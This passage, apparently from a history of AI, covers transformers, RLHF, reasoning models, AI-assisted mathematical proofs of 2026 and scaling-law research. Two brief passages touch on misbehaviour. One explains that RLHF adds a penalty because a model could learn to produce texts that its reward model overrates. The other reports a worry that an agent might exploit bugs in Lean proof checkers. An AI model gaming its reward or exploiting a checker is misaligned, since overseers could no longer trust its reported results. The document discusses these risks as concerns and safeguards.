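A person who knows how to carry digits can add numbers of any length. GPT-3 had evidently learned a less general method, or could not do that many steps before answering. On LAMBADA, examples raised its score from 76% to 86%, partly by showing that the answer had to be a single word. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, compared with 25% for guessing.

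DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a milestone in biology, predicts the shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a biennial contest, compared predicted shapes with new laboratory results that the contestants had not seen. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best team. DeepMind built the core of the network from attention layers, but the design differed greatly from a standard transformer. The network worked on two tables at once, one of related proteins from other species and one of pairs of amino acids, and passed information between them.

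Image generation advanced mainly through diffusion models. During training, the program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases, so the image gradually disappears. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise, and the loss is the average squared error of that estimate. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, for up to a thousand steps. In 2021 an OpenAI diffusion model scored 4.59 on a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real photographs, where 0 is a perfect match. The best earlier type of model scored 6.95.

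DALL·E 2 (April 2022) and Stable Diffusion (August 2022) made pictures from written descriptions. In Stable Diffusion, a transformer encoded the description, but the network that produced the image by removing noise was largely convolutional, with attention layers in between. Developers began using transformers for this step too, starting with research published in December 2022, after image generation had become a mass-market product.

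In the summer of 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model further trained on Python code from GitHub. OpenAI wrote 164 small programming problems and ran each answer against a set of tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first try, while GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred tries per problem, Codex produced at least one answer that passed the tests for 70.2% of them, though this is much less useful to someone who has no tests to pick out the good answer.

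MATH is a collection of problems from American high-school contests, on which computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. Planned Obsolescence puts the best model's score at about 7% in January 2021. In June 2022 the score jumped to 50% with Google's Minerva, a large transformer with extra training on scientific text.

### Human feedback, ChatGPT and GPT-4

A model that only predicts text is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions, if that is a likely continuation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to give the answers people wanted, and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI and DeepMind had published the underlying method in June 2017, the same month as the transformer, and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

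About 40 contractors first wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own replies to the same prompt. From these rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$. For a pair of replies in which people preferred A to B, its loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The fraction is the probability the reward model gives to the human choice. If A scores two points more than B, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If B scores two points more, the loss is 2.13. In the last stage, the language model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's parameters to raise the scores. A penalty limited how far the language model moved from its starting point, since it might otherwise have learned to produce odd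 texts that the reward model overrated.

Contractors preferred replies from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to replies from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. The further training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT used less than 2% of the compute that had gone into GPT-3. It probably added little knowledge, and scores on some standard tests fell. Contractors preferred the small model because they were judging how well a reply served its purpose, and GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked.

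OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, having used the same method to train a somewhat newer model for conversation. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. ChatGPT, a transformer decoder, could hold a sensible conversation, but it also stated falsehoods fluently, as the 2015 LSTM trained on film subtitles had.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was a transformer but withheld its size and most details of its training. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, which Planned Obsolescence compares with an estimated 89.8% for experts in each subject. OpenAI also reported that it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Eric Martínez, a legal scholar, argued in 2024 that the comparison group contained many people who had already failed the exam. Against a more typical group, he put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile overall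 and at about the 48th on the essays. The ranking depended on which people GPT-4 was compared with, as had the 2016 claim about speech recognition.

### Reasoning models and long-running agents

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, a model without this training, solved 12%.

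OpenAI kept the method secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, along with its parameters. In DeepSeek's basic method, the model writes many solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in successful solutions more likely. An experimental version trained only this way, without human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same AIME. R1 is a transformer modified to reduce the cost of running it.

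The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six difficult problems for the world's best high-school students, each worth seven points. In 2024 two DeepMind systems solved four of the six, scoring one point short of a gold medal, but people had to translate the problems into formal language and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved every problem except the sixth, working in ordinary English and within the students' limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. Both scored 35 out of 42, the gold-medal threshold. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. In July 2026 several systems earned all 42 points, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026).

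Agents are language models that can take actions, such as running programs, and see the results. In October 2023 researchers at Princeton assembled SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real bugs and feature requests from software projects. A correct answer has to pass the project's tests. The best model at first, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 2% of them. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 resolved about 81% of a subset of 500 that people had checked for clarity. Part of the difference comes from the easier subset and from better software around the model.

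The research group METR measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. By April 2026 the best agents succeeded on 80% of software tasks that take an expert three hours, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In another test of persistence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the children's video game *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps spread over several months. A month later its successor, Fable, finished a remake in about 50 hours, close to what a ten-year-old would need, according to Planned Obsolescence.

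### The mathematics of 2026

The best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, according to Todd. AI systems also solved open problems, where nobody knew the answer beforehand or whether the available methods could reach it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, an internal OpenAI model solved a problem Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples.

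Most of these proofs used Lean, a language in which people or programs write every step of an argument explicitly enough for a small program, the kernel, to check. Human experts still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

#### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. It was the second of the seven to fall, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid:

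$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an outside force. The second equation keeps the density constant. The open question was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in finite time. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until the speed grows without bound, while the total energy stays finite. The official wording of the problem allows such a force.

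OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of around 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million novels. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

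The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, who had produced infinite speeds by stacking infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. The layers' combined force was not smooth, and the agents overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI models to solve the version without viscosity but with a force, and had announced their solution twelve hours earlier. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up their approach after hearing of their progress. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort but denies having seen the pair's work. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of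 its products had helped improve its models.

#### The October collection

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, by the count in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*. The best known was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, a player has to colour the points of a network, and each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point and following the links. The conjecture is that, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied from one in which at most 1% can, and that the same is true for percentages as close to 100 and 0 as one likes. NP-hard means that a fast method would also solve a huge class of problems for which no one knows a fast method.

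The theorem settles how well fast algorithms can approximate many other problems. One is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

Human experts had been getting close. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of the proof on 11 September. Three days later he and two graduate students published a 95-page proof of a weaker statement related to the conjecture, according to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Aaronson's wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to read it. She also found in it a "completely new bizarre code", unlike those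 the experts had been using.

Some of the other results in the collection had been checked more thoroughly than others. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 the next day because of a sign error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, marks which results have Lean proofs and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Its entries include a faster way to multiply large matrices, whose running time grows like $n^{2.25}$ instead of about $n^{2.37}$, and a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Aaronson noted that one answer, on building quantum computations, was the opposite of what most specialists had expected.

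#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable complex numbers $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which has a natural extension to all other values except 1. The function is zero at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part ½. These zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, and the hypothesis keeps the irregularity about as small as it can be.

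On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Alpöge published no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The proof took months of repeated work with an expert guiding the model, whereas most of OpenAI's October results had come from a single prompt.

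The checking took about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the steps. Number theorists had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false argument. Joachim Breitner had only just written one of them, after AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers and people began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

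Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how "digested" they were. The least digested was the Riemann proof, which has been verified but which nobody has read. Another was a stronger version of the Navier–Stokes result by Alpöge and Buckmaster, without an outside force, which Tao found readable but incomplete. On the same day, a colleague posted a separate 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

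#### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own about four hours afterwards. The theorem compares two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both use every way of choosing one number from each row with no two in the same column, and multiply the numbers in each choice. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the others, while the permanent adds them all. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates that the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

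The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. For a table with 20 rows, both formulas have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products when written out in full, but cancellation lets a computer find the determinant in a few thousand steps. With the best known method for the permanent, the work keeps doubling as the table grows, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no method using only additions and multiplications could do much better, and the new proofs confirm this. They leave open the more famous P versus NP question, because ordinary computers can also manipulate the individual bits of a number.

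Both proofs come with Lean versions. They share some ideas but differ at key points, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Two companies reached it within hours of each other, which suggests that the ability was no longer limited to one model.

The transformer's part in these results is harder to determine. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof describes the agents, their tools and their schedule, but not the design of the network. The leading companies have published little about their architectures since GPT-4. Their models probably descend from the transformer, as the leading models with public parameters do, but people outside the companies don't know how much the design has changed since 2017.

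### What came slowly

Household robots have made much less progress. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though slowly and with mistakes. Later that year a contest called the BEHAVIOR Challenge tested programs on 50 household tasks in a detailed simulation. The winner earned 26% of the available credit, counting partial credit for unfinished tasks. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and planned to have human operators control it remotely for chores it had not mastered.

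Models have also been unreliable at visual tasks. BLINK, a 2024 test, consists of questions that people can answer at a glance, such as which of two points in a photograph is closer to the camera. People scored 96%, GPT-4's vision model 51% and random guessing 38%. In September 2025, people got 89% right on a test of reading clock faces, while the best model tested got 13%. Later models may well do much better on both tests. In August 2026, however, Planned Obsolescence still could not find an example of a program turning a one-paragraph prompt into a convincing four-minute video with two characters and a coherent plot. The best videos showed simple scenes, such as fish swimming.

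The same review found no documented case of an agent organising a children's birthday party from start to finish, although each part seemed achievable, and it judged a wedding with 100 guests to be far off. Agents playing the card game *Slay the Spire 2* with software tailored to it won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. These tasks require little specialised knowledge but many ordinary decisions in a row, with few chances to undo a bad one.

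### Reading the record

Lists of milestones tend to leave out failures. In September 2026, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and announced a solution to one. In August, the Chinese site that later carried 张's report had run a headline saying that Anthropic had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Most failed attempts never make a headline, so readers can't tell from the successes how often a system solves problems of similar difficulty.

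Planned Obsolescence points out that its own milestones were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Chess, olympiad problems and Lean proofs all have a clear test of success that a developer can also use as a training signal, while a task like arranging a wedding does not. A long list of solved problems can therefore exaggerate how broad the progress has been, even if every entry is accurate.

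A single success is also weak evidence of how well a system works in regular use. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on their own projects, with AI tools for about half the tasks. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speed-up, but the comparison was unreliable because many programmers had been unwilling to work without AI. In October 2026 Todd found no large effect of AI on GDP or employment so far.

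Every major language milestone after early 2018 came from a transformer, while AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and the first popular image generators succeeded mainly because of other designs. But GPT-3 also had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the first GPT, and far more text and computing power. The dates alone are therefore not enough to show how much the transformer mattered. That takes experiments that change the design, the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing power one at a time.

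## Scaling experiments and what more compute and data bought

To measure the effect of scale, researchers train a family of models that differ only in size or in the amount of training data, and fit a curve to the results. The fitted formula is a scaling law. The first broad experiment of this kind came out in December 2017, six months after the transformer. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took large training sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each set into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model size for every portion. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

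$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{-\beta}.$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the task. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a given factor always shrinks the error by the same proportion. The exponent $\beta$ determines how much extra data a given improvement would take, and the table shows these amounts, calculated from the measured exponents. For the two language models the error is the loss, and for the other tasks it is the share of wrong outputs.

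| Task | Exponent $\beta$ | Data to cut the error by 10% | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 1.4 times as much | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 2.3 times | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 3 times | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 5 times | 39,000 times |

Language improved by far the least with each doubling of training data. Theory had predicted scaling exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were much smaller, and the team could not explain why.

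They also compared designs and found that LSTMs and a quite different kind of recurrent network had almost the same exponent for predicting words. Switching to a better training algorithm lowered the error of the character models by about 5% at every size but hardly changed the exponent. In these tests, a better design lowered the error by a fixed proportion, and only more data kept it falling. None of the networks was a transformer, so the experiment didn't show whether a new architecture could change the exponent.

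The power law also had limits for both small and large datasets. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. With large datasets, ambiguous or mislabelled examples must keep the error above some minimum, though none of the real tasks had reached it.

### OpenAI's curves for transformers

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformer decoders with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

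$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is the training compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

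By the third formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. A loss of 3.0, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, would fall to 2.67 (about 14 tokens) with ten times the compute and to 2.38 (about 11) with a hundred times. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists an exponent of 0.048 from a later check at much larger scale, almost the same as OpenAI's 0.050.

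Changing the transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same.

The most influential result concerned how to divide a budget. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

With a fixed amount of compute, $C$, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew like $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of text like $C^{0.27}$. Ten times the compute therefore called for a model more than five times as large but less than twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, 530 billion,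 yet all three were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

DeepMind repeated the exercise with larger models and got a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
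- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. The loss formed a valley, because small models had too few parameters and large ones got too little text.
- They fitted a single formula to all the runs.

In three estimates, the best model size grew with training compute $C$ as $C^{0.50}$, $C^{0.49}$ and $C^{0.46}$, compared with OpenAI's $C^{0.73}$. Parameters and training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, and the largest models of the day were much too big for the amount of text they had trained on.

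To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. It also needed less compute to run. Some of the improvement may have other causes, because Chinchilla used a better training algorithm and its larger training set was more likely to contain test material. But both models fit the prediction the team had made from the small runs.

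The formula in the third method was

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little text. The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. Their error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula,

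$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}},$$

agrees with 20 tokens per parameter.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, $D = 20N$ and $C = 6ND = 120N^2$, so the same compute could train a model with $N = \sqrt{3.15\times10^{23}/120}$, or about 51 billion parameters, on about 1 trillion tokens.

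| | GPT-3 as trained | Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for too few parameters | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Penalty for too little text | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss | 2.01 | 1.99 |

By the same formula, the smaller model could match GPT-3's predicted loss with about 40% less training compute, even though the improvement in loss looks tiny. It would also need less than a third as much compute per token to run. These figures are only illustrative because DeepMind's text and tokens differed from OpenAI's.

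Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. The formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, Chinchilla would typically give the true text about 100 billion times the probability that Gopher would. Chinchilla also scored nearly eight percentage points higher on MMLU.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled this decline over about 130 billion tokens in every run, so measurements taken earlier underestimated how well a shorter run could do with a schedule matched to its length.

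This turned out to be a minor factor. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the OpenAI result and then changed one thing at a time, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from OpenAI's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for the estimated effect of batch size, the amount of text per training step.

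| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, without the decline | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model it can account for most of the arithmetic, so leaving it out of the count made small models seem to need far less compute than they did. OpenAI's warm-up, an opening phase with a reduced learning rate, lasted for 1.6 billion tokens, more than some small models should have trained on in total. OpenAI's batches of about half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred training steps. All these problems affected small models most, so they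 changed the slope of the curve.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the gap to how parameters were counted. They took DeepMind's formula, left out the embeddings as OpenAI had done, and simulated models of the sizes OpenAI had used. This alone gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, the related correction for the last layer closed only about two fifths of the gap. The two papers disagree about how much of the gap parameter counting explains, but both support DeepMind's split and trace the error to extrapolation from very small models.

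Extrapolation is still risky. *Skaling* (2026) adds one exponent to the standard formula by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power. At the compute used for the largest models, the two formulas give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by up to a factor of 100. The best ratio also depends on how heavily the model will be used. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers who expect heavy use train smaller models on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

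### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The loss falls smoothly, but some skills seemed to arrive all at once. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve for the small models. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

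| Ability | First model that had it | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

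GPT-3 did no better than chance on the last example. Its developers suspected that its decoder design was the problem and suggested trying a network that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, also a decoder, succeeded with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^{10}$.

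| Chance of getting each token right | Score on whole answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When a long answer counts only if every token is right, steady progress on single tokens appears as a long flat stretch in the scores followed by a sudden jump. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the team produced similar jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them just as strictly. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six of their tasks improved while the scores were still flat. They objected, however, that many of their examples were multiple-choice questions, which don't require long answers.

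Later experiments support both sides in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored MMLU answers by the probability the model gave to the right option, which can change gradually, but the scores stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models of the same size that started from different random parameters. On tasks such as adding long numbers, the models split into those that had learned the method and those that had not, even under gradual scoring. Larger models were more likely to have learned it.

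*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traced such jumps in small language models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, to the moment in training when the model learned the attention pattern a task required. This moment varied at random from run to run. So harsh scoring explains only some of the reported leaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens within networks, reaches the same conclusion.

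### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

OpenAI used scaling laws to plan GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Customers, governments and forecasters care more about what a model can do, which is much harder to predict from scaling laws.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how multiple-choice scores are calculated and found one reason they are hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 1% and the most probable wrong option 0.5%, while a larger model gives them 2% and 3%. The larger model's loss on the right answer has fallen from 4.6 to 3.9, but it now gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore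 requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, which the scaling laws for loss don't cover. On a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer closely tracked compute for about 90% of the questions, but its probability relative to the other options did so for only 40%.

Average performance over many tests changes more smoothly with scale than performance on single tests. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that a simple trend from small models fitted well in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes in the set-up could reverse the trend. The relationship between pretraining loss and ability has held up better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites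 evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities even if their sizes and architectures differ, provided they trained on the same data.

The scaling laws gave forecasters in 2020 reason to be confident that larger models would predict text better, but little guidance on when a model would pass a bar exam or write a working program.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

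Developers can also use compute after pretraining, either for reinforcement learning or for longer reasoning on each question. DeepSeek's experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME without further pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the training program checked final answers, ran the model's code and rewarded a set format.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. It then selected good answers from the model, combined them with other material into about 800,000 training examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

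The AIME figures combine two effects, because this kind of training also leads the model to reason at greater length. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as one with 100 tokens. A developer pretrains a model once, but the model uses compute to reason about every question. If users asked the 51-billion-parameter model from the example above a billion questions, and it used 10,000 tokens on each, answering them would take about three times as much compute as training it.

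Another way to use more compute is to attempt each problem many times. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred. If every attempt at every problem had had a 28.8% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them, so Codex must have had almost no chance on many of the problems it still failed.

Researchers have begun to fit scaling laws to reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), each tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning added a fixed number of points to the score. This straight-line trend can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, and earlier work had used an S-shaped curve that levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both shapes to the same runs. They matched the data about equally well, and the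 better predictor of later results varied by run and test. The current data therefore can't show where the gains will stop. The choice of training problems also mattered, as a run on mathematics and code improved faster on all five tests than the comparison run.

Reinforcement learning from scratch in games may be easier to predict. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolated successfully to a hundred times the compute in two game worlds. Extrapolation worked much better with Elo ratings, a measure of relative playing strength from chess, than with average game scores. But in one of the games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

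### Does pretraining have diminishing returns?

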